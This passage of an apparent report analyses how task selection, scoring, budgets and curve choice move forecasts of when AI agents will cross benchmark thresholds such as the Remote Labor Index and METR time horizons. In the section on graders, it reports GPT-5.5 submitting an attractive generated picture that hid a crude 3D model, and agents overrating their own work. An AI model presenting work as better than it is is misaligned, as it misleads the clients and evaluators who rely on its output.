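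Mertens and colleagues use this flat relationship to argue that AI will improve gradually across many tasks, like a rising tide, and will rarely go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding in a short time. They think this gives governments some time to prepare. But a flat relationship with length means that short and long projects improve together, and it doesn't limit how fast they improve. The success rate on the Remote Labor Index is also flat across project lengths, yet it has risen about sixteenfold in a year.

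They call their projection an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its past pace, and they list reasons it could slow, including limits on computing power. But the projection is an upper bound only if progress cannot speed up, and both METR's data and the index suggest that it has sped up since the survey ended.

### Whether the errors run one way

Most of the forecasts that extended a long-run average came out too low, including METR's seven-month trend and the line through the index's early scores. The forecasts that came out too high either assumed further acceleration, as *AI 2027* did, or concerned scores near the top of a benchmark, as did Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87%. So forecasts have tended to underestimate agents, but mainly when they were made from low scores.

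The Remote Labor Index may exaggerate that tendency, since it attracts attention partly because its scores rose so fast. Studies of consumer products that took off have the same bias. A fairer test would take every benchmark whose best score at launch was under 5% and check each one a year later, including those that nobody writes about any more. Hong and colleagues' observation that AI systems keep saturating new benchmarks suggests that many would show a large rise, but it doesn't establish how many.

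The next forecasts could be too high because the agents' early successes came in a few kinds of work, and the remaining projects may be harder. Judgment could also be a bottleneck. METR's November tests included some open-ended work, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful. However, scores on the index rose quickly even though most of its projects can't be checked by a program.

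A slowdown would delay distant thresholds much more than near ones. At the average pace since the index launched, the best score would reach 50% in December 2026 and 90%, the break-even rate for a $200 project with attempts that cost $150, in August 2027. If progress returned to the slower pace between Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, the score would reach 50% less than three months later, in March 2027, but it would not reach 90% until early 2029.

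## How the choice of tasks and scoring moves the crossing date

A line through the early scores on the Remote Labor Index gave dates that were months too late. Agents may have begun to improve faster, but the date also depends on the benchmark. A score averages an agent's results over tasks of different difficulty, so agents can get the same first score on two sets of tasks but reach 50% on them almost a year apart, even while improving at the same steady pace. Changes to the agents' software, their budget or the grading can also move the date.

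### Two benchmarks with the same first score

Item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, puts agents and tasks on one scale. In its simplest form, an agent with ability θ attempts a task with difficulty b, and the log-odds of success are

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each further unit of ability adds one unit to the log-odds.

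Suppose every task in benchmark A has difficulty 4. In benchmark B, 40% of the tasks have difficulty 3 and the rest have difficulty 9.

| Agent's ability | Score on benchmark A | Score on benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 29.6% |
| 6 | 88.1% | 40.9% |
| 8 | 98.2% | 55.9% |

Agents reach 50% on A at an ability of 4. On B, they finish most of the easier tasks, but their success rate levels off near 40% and reaches 50% only at an ability of about 7.4. If ability rose by 0.31 units a month, the rate at which the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2, agents would reach 50% on A after 13 months and on B after 24.

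The mix of task difficulties shifts the crossing date much less for low thresholds than for high ones. Success rates on the two benchmarks reach 13%, the break-even point for a $600 project with $50 attempts, about two weeks apart. They reach 30%, the break-even point with $150 attempts, about three months apart. A forecaster who doesn't know the mix can still predict reasonably well when low thresholds will be crossed.

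The early scores give almost no warning of the stall. At an ability of 2, an agent would complete about 29 of 240 tasks on A and 26 on B, a gap well within chance. Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the index is close to the level where B stalls, and we can't tell from a single score whether the index is built like A or like B. The rise from 15.8% to 41.3% took 1.3 units of ability if the index is like A, but 3.5 units if it is like B, because agents would have gained a lot of ability while the score hardly moved.

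Results for individual projects would help show whether a benchmark is like A, where every project is equally hard, or like B. Two equally able agents that each complete 48 of 240 projects would share about 10 successes on a benchmark like A and about 24 on one like B. The public leaderboard from Scale Labs gives only a total for each agent.

METR's software tasks vary a lot in difficulty, even when they take people equally long. METR has each model attempt a task several times. If the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length, the attempts would all succeed or all fail for about 60% of model-task pairs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that this happens for 83% of them. A model can usually either do a given task or not, so its average score mostly reflects how many tasks of each kind the designers included.

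### What happened when METR changed its tasks

In January 2026, METR changed the task set it uses to estimate time horizons and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Because the models were the same, comparing the old and new estimates shows how much a forecast depends on the tasks.

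| Model | Horizon on the old tasks | Horizon on the new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

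Estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR did not retest the oldest models and used their old estimates in both calculations.

Much of the change came from models too old to show the current state of AI. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, horizons grew 54-fold on the old tasks and 91-fold on the new ones. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4's lower estimate on the new tasks.

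If a forecaster starts from Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025 and extends the trend since 2023, the horizon reaches 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of work, in March 2028 on the old tasks and September 2027 on the new ones. With the trend since 2024, it reaches 167 hours in June 2027 on the old tasks and February 2027 on the new ones. Changing the tasks therefore moves the date by four to six months, and changing the trend's starting year moves it by seven to nine.

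METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The new doubling time lies inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this is only weak reassurance, because the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 155 were in the old set, 102 of them unchanged.

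The comparison is imperfect because METR also changed the software in which it runs the models. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes with the new software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. But when METR ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, the horizons were nearly identical. METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

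The additional long tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

### How realistic METR's tasks are

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial for the trend to mean much. METR itself had listed the main ways its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom ruins the result, and nothing in the environment changes unless the agent changes it. METR also rated its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" found in real work. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

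The 30% figure comes from METR's original 2025 paper, when the best model had a horizon of about one hour, so it does not describe current models. If messy work only shortens agents' horizons by a fixed factor, they reach the threshold later, but their horizons grow at the same pace. METR wrote that its conclusion would hold even if its measurements were off by a factor of 10. A factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, or a delay of 23 months at the original seven-month doubling time and 12 months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months from Kinniment and colleagues.

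Witkin's more serious criticism concerns the people whose working times define the scale. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. On tasks from METR's own code, the engineers who maintain that code were 5 to 18 times faster than METR's recruits. If horizons keep doubling at the most recent rate, dividing them by those factors would delay any crossing date by 8 to 15 months.

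Whether that correction is right depends on whom the agent would replace. A company that would otherwise hire an outside contractor should compare the agent with someone new to the code, but one that would give the job to the engineer who wrote the code should use that engineer's faster time, which means the agent crosses the threshold later.

Defenders of the graph reply that a constant error in human times would shift the curve without changing its slope. Witkin answers that the error probably isn't constant, since expertise may save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones. For example, if an expert's time grew as the 0.8 power of the recorded time, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.5 months.

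ErnestScribbler's reanalysis tested part of Witkin's criticism and barely changed the doubling time. METR had also counted only successful human attempts. Accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, which goes against Witkin, because the tasks were harder for people than the recorded times suggest. So Witkin's criticism is strong against the claim that a model can do "five hours" of work, but weaker against the trend.

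### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon also requires that success fall as tasks get longer. METR's basic model, for a task that takes a person t minutes, is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β is the drop in log-odds each time the task doubles in length. The horizon is the length at which P is 50%, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. Because β is in the denominator of the exponent, small changes in α or β can move the horizon a lot when β is close to zero.

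The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index stays flat or rises slightly with project length, so β is zero or negative. If β is zero, the horizon does not exist. If β is negative, the model would succeed more than half the time on projects longer than the horizon and less than half the time on shorter ones, which is the reverse of what "horizon" means.

Even when β is positive, a small value can give absurd horizons. In the survey of workers by Mertens and colleagues, a task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27. If that held on the index, a model that succeeded on 41.3% of projects of the median length, 11.5 hours, would have a horizon of about 34 minutes. Raising its success rate by 19 percentage points, to 60%, would lengthen the horizon to about 365 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work.

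Human time predicts difficulty well for coding, and METR's software tasks confirm this overall, despite the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that METR found a low correlation between human time and success on video understanding tasks. The index has many video, audio and 3D projects, which may be hard for agents mainly because they require seeing or hearing, largely regardless of the amount of work.

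*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* warns that the nearly straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time might also break down for software tasks longer than the current limit of about 30 hours. If 100-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 30-hour ones, a small improvement would move horizons through that range, and the forecast date for reaching 167 hours would be too late.

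### Estimating task length from models' results

Timing people is expensive, so *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) uses item-response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from which models succeed on it. Its version of the formula adds a number for each task that measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. *BRIDGE* then converts difficulty into human time using METR's 170 timed tasks. On those tasks, difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a task about 2.26 times as long.

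Liu and colleagues used models' results alone to estimate how long tasks in other benchmarks take humans. On this measure, the length of task that the best models complete with 50% success doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. They treat this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because the conversion from difficulty to time comes from METR's tasks.

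This conversion would mislead on the Remote Labor Index. Transcribing music takes a skilled person little time, but the method would treat it as a long job because current models fail at it. The resulting number of hours would reflect how hard the task is for AI, not how long it takes a person.

The method also works poorly when success rates are near zero. Liu and colleagues left out the tasks that no model had solved in Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, because the difficulty estimates for those tasks were unreliable. The six agents in the index's first round had 25 successes between them, so at least 215 of the 240 projects went unsolved. Leaving those out would remove about nine-tenths of the benchmark and raise Manus's success rate from 2.5% to at least 24%.

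### Better software and larger budgets

Even with a fixed set of tasks, a score can rise because testers give the agents more resources. At the index's launch, Scale Labs allowed each agent up to $30 per project. By July 2026, the organizers ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the companies' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and added a tool for operating a desktop with the mouse and keyboard. The agents had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one.

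The organizers also added a critic, a separate agent that compares each piece of work with the client's brief and sends it back for revision until it approves the work or the budget runs out. Agents tend to overrate their own work, and the Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results. The center also raised the budget to $50 per project, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose higher prices would otherwise have stopped many projects before they were finished.

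No one has published how much of the rise came from each change. If Fable 5 would have scored 10% under the original conditions, and the remaining 5.8 points came from a one-time improvement in software and budget, the slope from October 2025 to July 2026 would be 0.16 log-odds units a month instead of 0.22. Starting from 15.8%, the score would then reach 50% in about 10 months instead of 7.5. Treating the one-time gain as part of the trend would therefore have brought the forecast forward by almost three months.

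Rerunning an older model under the new conditions would measure this directly. Rerunning Opus 4.6, which scored 4.17%, would cost at most $12,000 in model use with a $50 limit. Three graders would need about 137 hours in total at the launch average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation.

Leaving the conditions unchanged also causes problems, because a budget that was adequate for one model can hide the abilities of the next. If an expensive model is limited to $30, its score may mostly reflect how quickly it spends money. But raising the limit changes what the score means to a client. The median project on the index cost $200, so a $150 attempt uses up three-quarters of the price before anyone has checked the result. Agents will be able to do half of the projects for up to $150 each before they can do half for up to $30 each.

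### Graders who cannot keep up

The Center for AI Safety's attempt to replace human graders with an AI judge shows how a scoring method can create a trend. The judge is an agent that opens the tested agent's work and the professional's in real applications, then decides whether a client would accept the tested agent's work. The team set one threshold so that the judge's overall acceptance rate on four earlier models was close to the human graders' rate of 3.3%, then tried the judge on two newer models.

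| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Only 32 of the 960 projects used for calibration had been accepted, and nearly all the rest were bad work. Newer models' failures look more polished. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. Catching this requires opening the 3D file, and the Center for AI Safety notes that operating such software is one of the skills today's agents are weakest at, so the judge shares this weakness with the agents it grades.

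A forecaster who combined the 2.5% from October 2025 with the judge's score for Opus 4.8 in July 2026 would have expected 50% in January 2027. Replacing the judge's score with the human score moves that date 11 months later, to December 2027.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It can help choose between two agents, but it cannot establish when agents will cross a threshold. The same concern applies to other benchmarks. OpenAI reports that its automated grader for GDPval agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with one another, and Liu and colleagues used an AI judge for the GDPval results in *BRIDGE*.

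Partial credit can have an even larger effect. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task. In October, Hong and colleagues reported an average score of 65%, but they used different tasks and scoring, so the difference doesn't measure eight months of progress. In November, Hong found that no model met the standard for an employee's work, so an all-or-nothing score would still have been zero.

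### Whether capability has a natural scale

Some critics argue that the problem goes deeper than the choice of tasks, because AI capability has no natural scale. Degrees on a thermometer are equal steps, so we can tell whether a room is warming faster than it was an hour ago. Benchmark scores rank models, but a gain from 10% to 20% may not be the same amount of progress as one from 50% to 60%. Without equal steps, these critics say, the question of whether AI is speeding up has no definite answer.

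How large an advance in time horizon looks depends on whether it is measured in hours or doublings. By Cotra's figures, the horizon rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6. That gain of about 7 hours was larger than all the progress before it, but it was only about 1.3 doublings on a curve that had already doubled many times. Critics add that people need disproportionately more time as tasks get harder, so exponential growth in hours may partly reflect how human working time increases with difficulty, while the AI improves at a steady rate.

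*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* gives the strongest reply for METR's data. It estimates each model's ability from successes and failures, as in the formula for benchmarks A and B, without converting that ability into hours. After rescaling, these abilities are almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons, so the steady trend on METR's logarithmic chart does not depend on the conversion to human time. The ability estimates still depend on the same tasks and on the assumption that success follows a logistic curve.

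The dispute matters most for the apparent speed-up in 2024. By Witkin's count, METR's original set had 66 single-step tasks that take a person seconds and 97 engineering tasks that mostly take minutes or hours. On a task with many steps, a small gain in reliability per step produces a large gain in success. The trend could therefore have steepened once models moved on from the short tasks, even if reliability per step was improving no faster.

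The speed-up appears in several of Epoch AI's measures, so it is less likely to be an accident of one task set. The critics reply that designers added many harder reasoning tests in the same period, which may have distorted all the measures in the same way. Epoch AI says few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models, which limits its analysis. The index partly avoids the problem of changing tests because its 240 projects have stayed the same, although its software and budgets have changed.

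The choice of scale affects only the forecast, since the date on which an agent first scored 15.8% is the same on every scale. Choosing a scale amounts to choosing a curve, because each S-curve is a straight line on some scale. The table shows the forecasts from extending a straight line through the October 2025 and July 2026 scores on five scales.

| Scale on which the line is straight | Forecast for November 2026 | Reaches 50% |
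|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the score (exponential) | 36% | December 2026 |
| Log-odds (logistic) | 31% | February 2027 |
| Position on a bell curve | 28% | April 2027 |
| Double logarithm (Gompertz) | 26% | July 2027 |
| Percentage points | 22% | June 2028 |

The actual score in November was 41.3%, so the exponential came closest. But it passes 100% in April 2027, so it is useless for any threshold much further away.

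## How to report the uncertainty of a crossing date

Straight lines drawn through the same two scores on five scales give 50% crossing dates from December 2026 to June 2028. A forecaster who publishes only one of those dates hides this range. An error bar helps only if it covers the most likely sources of error, and most published error bars omit some of them.

A crossing date can be wrong because an agent got lucky on the few tasks it completed, or because the benchmark's tasks are easier or harder than the work they stand for. The models that happened to be released and tested may lie above or below the general trend. The forecaster may have extended the wrong curve, or the trend may change after the forecast. The table shows which of these errors each of three common intervals covers.

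| Source of error | Interval from counts of successes | METR's interval for one model's time horizon | Interval from resampling the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few successes | yes | yes | partly, as scatter around the trend |
| Sample of tasks | yes, if the tasks are a random draw | yes | no |
| Sample of models | no | no | yes |
| Choice of curve | no | no | no |
| Change in the trend | no | no | no |

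The forecasts from the Remote Labor Index's early scores were too low mainly because the slope was too shallow. Part of that error was chance, which a good interval would have covered. The rest probably came from the trend speeding up, and none of the intervals in the table account for that.

### The interval for the index's first two scores

Luck alone makes a forecast from the first two scores almost useless. On the log-odds scale, s successes out of n tasks have a variance of about 1/s + 1/(n − s). That is 0.171 for Manus's 6 successes out of 240 and 0.104 for Opus 4.6's 10. Suppose that the scores are four months apart and their errors are independent. November 2026 comes nine months after the second score, so the line carries the gap between the scores forward another 2.25 times. If y₁ and y₂ are the two scores in log-odds, the forecast is

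y₂ + 2.25(y₂ − y₁) = 3.25y₂ − 2.25y₁

and its variance is 3.25² × 0.104 + 2.25² × 0.171, or about 1.97. The extrapolation has multiplied the errors in both scores. The standard error is 1.40, and the 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 69% around a central forecast of 12.5%.

The interval contained the actual score of 41.3%, but it also contained almost every other plausible score, including 4%, which would have meant no progress since February. The forecast gave about a 13% chance of a score at least as high as the actual one.

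The assumption of independent errors probably makes the interval too wide. Both agents attempted the same 240 projects, so a set that happened to contain many audio-editing jobs would have raised both scores. In a January note, METR (2026) similarly says that comparisons between models' time horizons are somewhat more precise than the separate estimates, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If the errors in the two index scores had a correlation of 0.5, the November interval would run from 2% to 50%.

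The interval also depends on the curve, even though every curve passes through the same two points.

| Curve through the first two scores | Forecast for November 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.5% | 0.9% to 69% |
| Exponential | 13.2% | 0.9% to 187% |
| Gompertz | 10.3% | 0.7% to 35% |

The exponential's upper limit is impossible. The Gompertz interval is the narrowest, but the real score fell outside it. The central forecasts differ by only three percentage points, so a forecaster who compared only those would have concluded that the choice of curve hardly mattered.

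### Why the range of dates includes "never"

To turn these intervals into a range of dates, the forecaster can check which future months' intervals contain 50%. With the logistic curve, every interval from September 2026 onward contains 50%, so the 95% range starts that month and has no upper end. The central date is February 2028.

The uncertainty of a crossing date is asymmetric because the waiting time is a distance divided by a speed. The line has to climb 3.14 log-odds units from Opus 4.6's score to reach 50%. At the estimated speed of 0.13 units a month, that takes 24 months, but the standard error of the speed is also 0.13. If the true speed is one standard error higher, the wait falls to 12 months. If it is one standard error lower, the speed is practically zero and the line never reaches 50%.

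If we treat the errors as normally distributed, we can calculate the chance of crossing by any given date. The last column repeats the calculation with the scores for October 2025 and July 2026.

| Date | Chance of reaching 50%, data to February 2026 | Chance of reaching 50%, data to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 12% | 6% |
| End of 2027 | 47% | 99% |
| End of 2028 | 61% | over 99% |
| End of 2030 | 72% | over 99% |
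| Never | 16% | under 0.1% |

The best score on a fixed benchmark cannot fall, so the 16% means that progress might stall. A 95% range for the crossing date includes "never" unless the rise between the two scores is clearly larger than the noise. Manus had 6 successes, so the second agent would have needed at least 16 to exclude "never".

By July the record was much clearer. The 95% range for the crossing date ran from about December 2026 to October 2027, with a central date in February 2027. The range was still lopsided, extending less than three months before the central date and more than seven months after it. The interval for the November score was 20% to 46%, which also contained the actual score.

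The 99% chance for the end of 2027 is far too confident, though, because it assumes a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. A curve with a ceiling of 40% passes through the same two scores and never reaches 50%. More successes would narrow the interval but would not make the choice of curve any safer. If a forecaster gave ceilings below 50% a probability of 10%, the chance of crossing by any date could not exceed 90%, however many projects the benchmark had.

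The 99% also depends on a single model. Without Fable 5, the central date would have been December 2027 instead of February.

### What goes into METR's intervals

METR reports its time horizons with intervals that account for more uncertainty than success counts alone. It described the method, called bootstrapping, in a note published in March 2026. METR draws task families (groups of similar tasks) at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It estimates the model's horizon from the resulting attempts and repeats the process many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the estimates.

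According to the note, the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 230 tasks have to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, so the estimate depends heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at each length.

Intervals can become very wide when a model nears the end of the task set. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its ability ends. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker estimates that adding or removing a single task could have moved the result to something like 8 or 20 hours. He was using an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours, made before METR corrected a modelling mistake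 that had raised recent horizons by up to a fifth.

The bootstrap fits the same type of curve every time, so it cannot show what a different type would give. Under METR's curve, a model almost never fails very short tasks. Real models sometimes do, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by changing every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record.

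METR also tried eleven other ways of relating success to task length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most results stayed inside the published intervals, but that is weak reassurance when an interval spans 5 to 66 hours. The intervals are narrower for older models, and the better-fitting curves in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* put some horizons of 2 to 15 minutes outside them.

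The bootstrap also leaves out errors in the human working times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

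ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by only 14%. This is compatible with METR's result because METR's correction moves the estimate itself. Widening an interval allows for errors in both directions but doesn't correct a biased estimate.

### Resampling the models to get a range of dates

Forecasting a date also requires a trend across models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) studies whether companies will build software instead of buying it. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of METR's horizons for leading models since 2023 and finds that the horizons doubled every 129 days. If that trend continues, a model will reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of skilled work, in September 2027.

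To get a range, Malo and colleagues drew new sets of models at random from the existing ones 10,000 times, refitted the line each time and recorded when it reached the threshold. The 5th to 95th percentiles of these dates run from April 2027 to February 2028. This range is nearly symmetric, unlike the one for the index, because the slope is estimated from many models and its error is small compared with the slope itself.

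Malo and colleagues state that the band reflects variation across the selected models, not uncertainty in METR's tasks. They call the dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when customers will stop buying software. In their own results, starting the trend in 2019 instead of 2023 gives a date of November 2028, nine months after the band ends.

They also ran a hindcast, fitting the trend only to leading models released before coding agents arrived in February 2025. All eight later models had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. If the line had been right and the models independent, the chance of all eight landing above it would have been 1 in 256. Successive models are not independent, but a change in the trend is still the more likely explanation, and it fits the acceleration that Epoch AI found.

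The line may also be the wrong shape. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, fits four growth curves to METR's data, and all four match the past data about equally well.

| Growth of ability over time | One-month horizon reached | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steady (an exponential in hours) | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
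| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | none |

The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the author's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. Even the intervals in the table are too narrow, because the reanalysis treats human working times as exact.

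Its date for steady growth is a year later than Malo and colleagues' date, and the two intervals do not overlap, although the doubling times are nearly identical (4.3 months and 129 days). The definition of a month probably explains most of the gap. A calendar month has about 730 hours, which takes 2.1 more doublings, or about nine more months, to reach than a month of 167 working hours.

The next table converts the errors into months for the 167-hour threshold, using a doubling time of 129 days. The last two rows are based on the differences between curves in the reanalysis.

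| What might be wrong | Size of the error | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | all horizons half or twice as long | 4 months either way |
| Curve from task length to success | horizons up to 35% shorter | up to 3 months later |
| Human working times | horizons up to 60% shorter | up to 6 months later |
| Which models are in the sample | the band from Malo and colleagues | 5 months either way |
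| First year of the trend | 2019 instead of 2023 | 14 months later |
| Growth is accelerating | quadratic instead of steady | 10 months earlier |
| Growth levels off | a ceiling on ability | possibly never |

The first three rows assume that every model's horizon shifts by the same factor. METR found that most of its corrections affect the newest models more than the older ones. These corrections would therefore flatten the trend as well as lower it, and would delay the crossing date by more than the table shows.

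### Older methods for growth curves

The usual formula for a prediction interval assumes that the best-fitting model is correct. Chatfield (1998) warns in his review, *Prediction Intervals*, that such intervals tend to be too narrow, because forecasts are usually less accurate than the model's fit to past data suggests.

Growth curves add difficulties because their parameters enter the formula non-linearly. Meade and Islam (1995), in *Prediction intervals for growth curve forecasts*, tested three solutions on simulated data. One approximates the curve linearly around the fitted parameters (a Taylor expansion) and calculates the variance from that. Another finds which combinations of parameters are plausible and examines their forecasts. The third is the bootstrap.

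The straight-line approximation of the date is the easiest method, but the most doubtful near the floor. As the two-score example showed, a modest error in the slope can turn a date two years away into "never", which the approximation can't capture. Examining combinations of parameters works better for S-curves, because different pairs of ceiling and midpoint can fit early data similarly well.

Meade and Islam also argue that planners need a region around the whole curve, not an interval at one date. When a forecaster gives a separate 95% interval for each of five years, the chance that all five contain the truth is about 77% if the errors are independent. The chance is higher in practice because a curve that is too low one year is usually too low the next.

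In 1994, Debecker and Modis published tables for estimating the expected error in an S-curve's ceiling from the noise in the data, the share of the curve already visible and the confidence level. Modis later complained that forecasters who quote an error often forget to state the confidence level. An error of ±10% usually means 68% confidence, so the real value falls outside the range almost one time in three. In his own summary, Modis misquotes the original study's rule of thumb, giving the confidence level as 95% instead of 90%.

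Modis also had to decide what counts as an error in the data. Nobody awarded Nobel prizes for several years during the Second World War. The count for those years is exactly zero, but a forecaster fitting the long-run trend has to treat the large shortfall as noise. Similarly, Fable 5.2 succeeded on exactly 99 projects, but a forecaster fitting a trend to benchmark scores still has to allow for some releases being much better than others. Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which was within the error his tables allowed.

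Bayesian methods can produce lopsided intervals directly. Bewley and Griffiths (2001) forecast the spread of compact discs in twelve countries with three variants of the logistic curve. Their Bayesian intervals matched the outcomes better than classical intervals did, in both width and asymmetry, and the Bayesian forecasts were also more accurate.

### Learning the size of the error from past forecasts

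A forecaster can also skip the theory and measure how wrong similar forecasts have been. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did this in 2016 for the costs of 66 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. If the forecaster estimates the constant from m years of data and forecasts τ years ahead, the variance of the error is approximately

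σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a shock. The first term comes from shocks that have not happened yet, and the second from having misjudged the constant. With 12 years of data and a forecast 12 years ahead, the two are equal and the standard error is 4.9σ. Even an endless record would only reduce it to 3.5σ, because old data contain nothing about future shocks. A straight-line fit with independent errors has no such term, so its intervals grow too slowly.

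Farmer and Lafond then made thousands of hindcasts and divided each error by the size the formula predicted. They refined the formula to allow for shocks correlated from one year to the next. The scaled errors from different technologies and horizons then followed roughly the same distribution, so they could attach a tested error range to a new forecast. Lafond and colleagues later used 51 products and technologies to do the same for experience curves, which relate a technology's cost to how much of it manufacturers have made, and found that the predicted errors matched the real ones reasonably well.

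The method can be tried on the Remote Labor Index, with log-odds in place of the logarithm of cost. The line through the first two scores predicted 7.8% for July 2026, but the actual score was 15.8%, an error of 0.80 log-odds units after five months. With this error, the formula gives a σ of about 0.24 per month. For the line through the October and July scores, the resulting interval for November is 13% to 59%, compared with 20% to 46% from counts of successes alone.

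But one past error is a very poor estimate of σ. To allow for that, statisticians would raise the multiplier from the usual 1.96 to 12.7, and the interval would then cover nearly every score from 0% to 100%. Farmer and Lafond got useful ranges by pooling errors from dozens of technologies. For agents, a forecaster would have to pool errors from many benchmarks, including those on which progress stalled.

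The pooled errors are likely to understate the chance that agents never cross the threshold, because a cost can keep halving but a benchmark runs out of tasks, and because the technologies in the cost data had lasted long enough to leave a record.

### What to state alongside the date

The threshold has to be specific enough that two people would agree on whether an agent has reached it. "A month of work" could mean 167 hours or 730. "80% success" is also ambiguous. The LessWrong reanalysis forecasts a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 if the task is of average difficulty for its length, and in October 2030 if it is a random task of that length, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate.

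The benchmark also has to be able to measure the crossing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set METR used until May 2026, so no one could have observed a 167-hour horizon with it. Adding longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If testers stop extending the set before agents reach the threshold, no one will be able to check the forecast, which is different from agents failing to reach the threshold.

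Ranges for a value on a fixed date are easier to check than ranges for a date. In January 2026, for example, Cotra published percentiles for the longest time horizon at the end of that year. In March, after Opus 4.6, she guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours if anyone could measure it. Because the January percentiles were on record, anyone could see by November that they had held up better than the revision.

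The table shows what a complete report might have looked like for a forecast made in spring 2026 from the index's first two scores.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | At least 120 of the 240 projects accepted by human graders, with the software and budget the organizers use at the time |
| Data cut-off | February 2026, with two scores |
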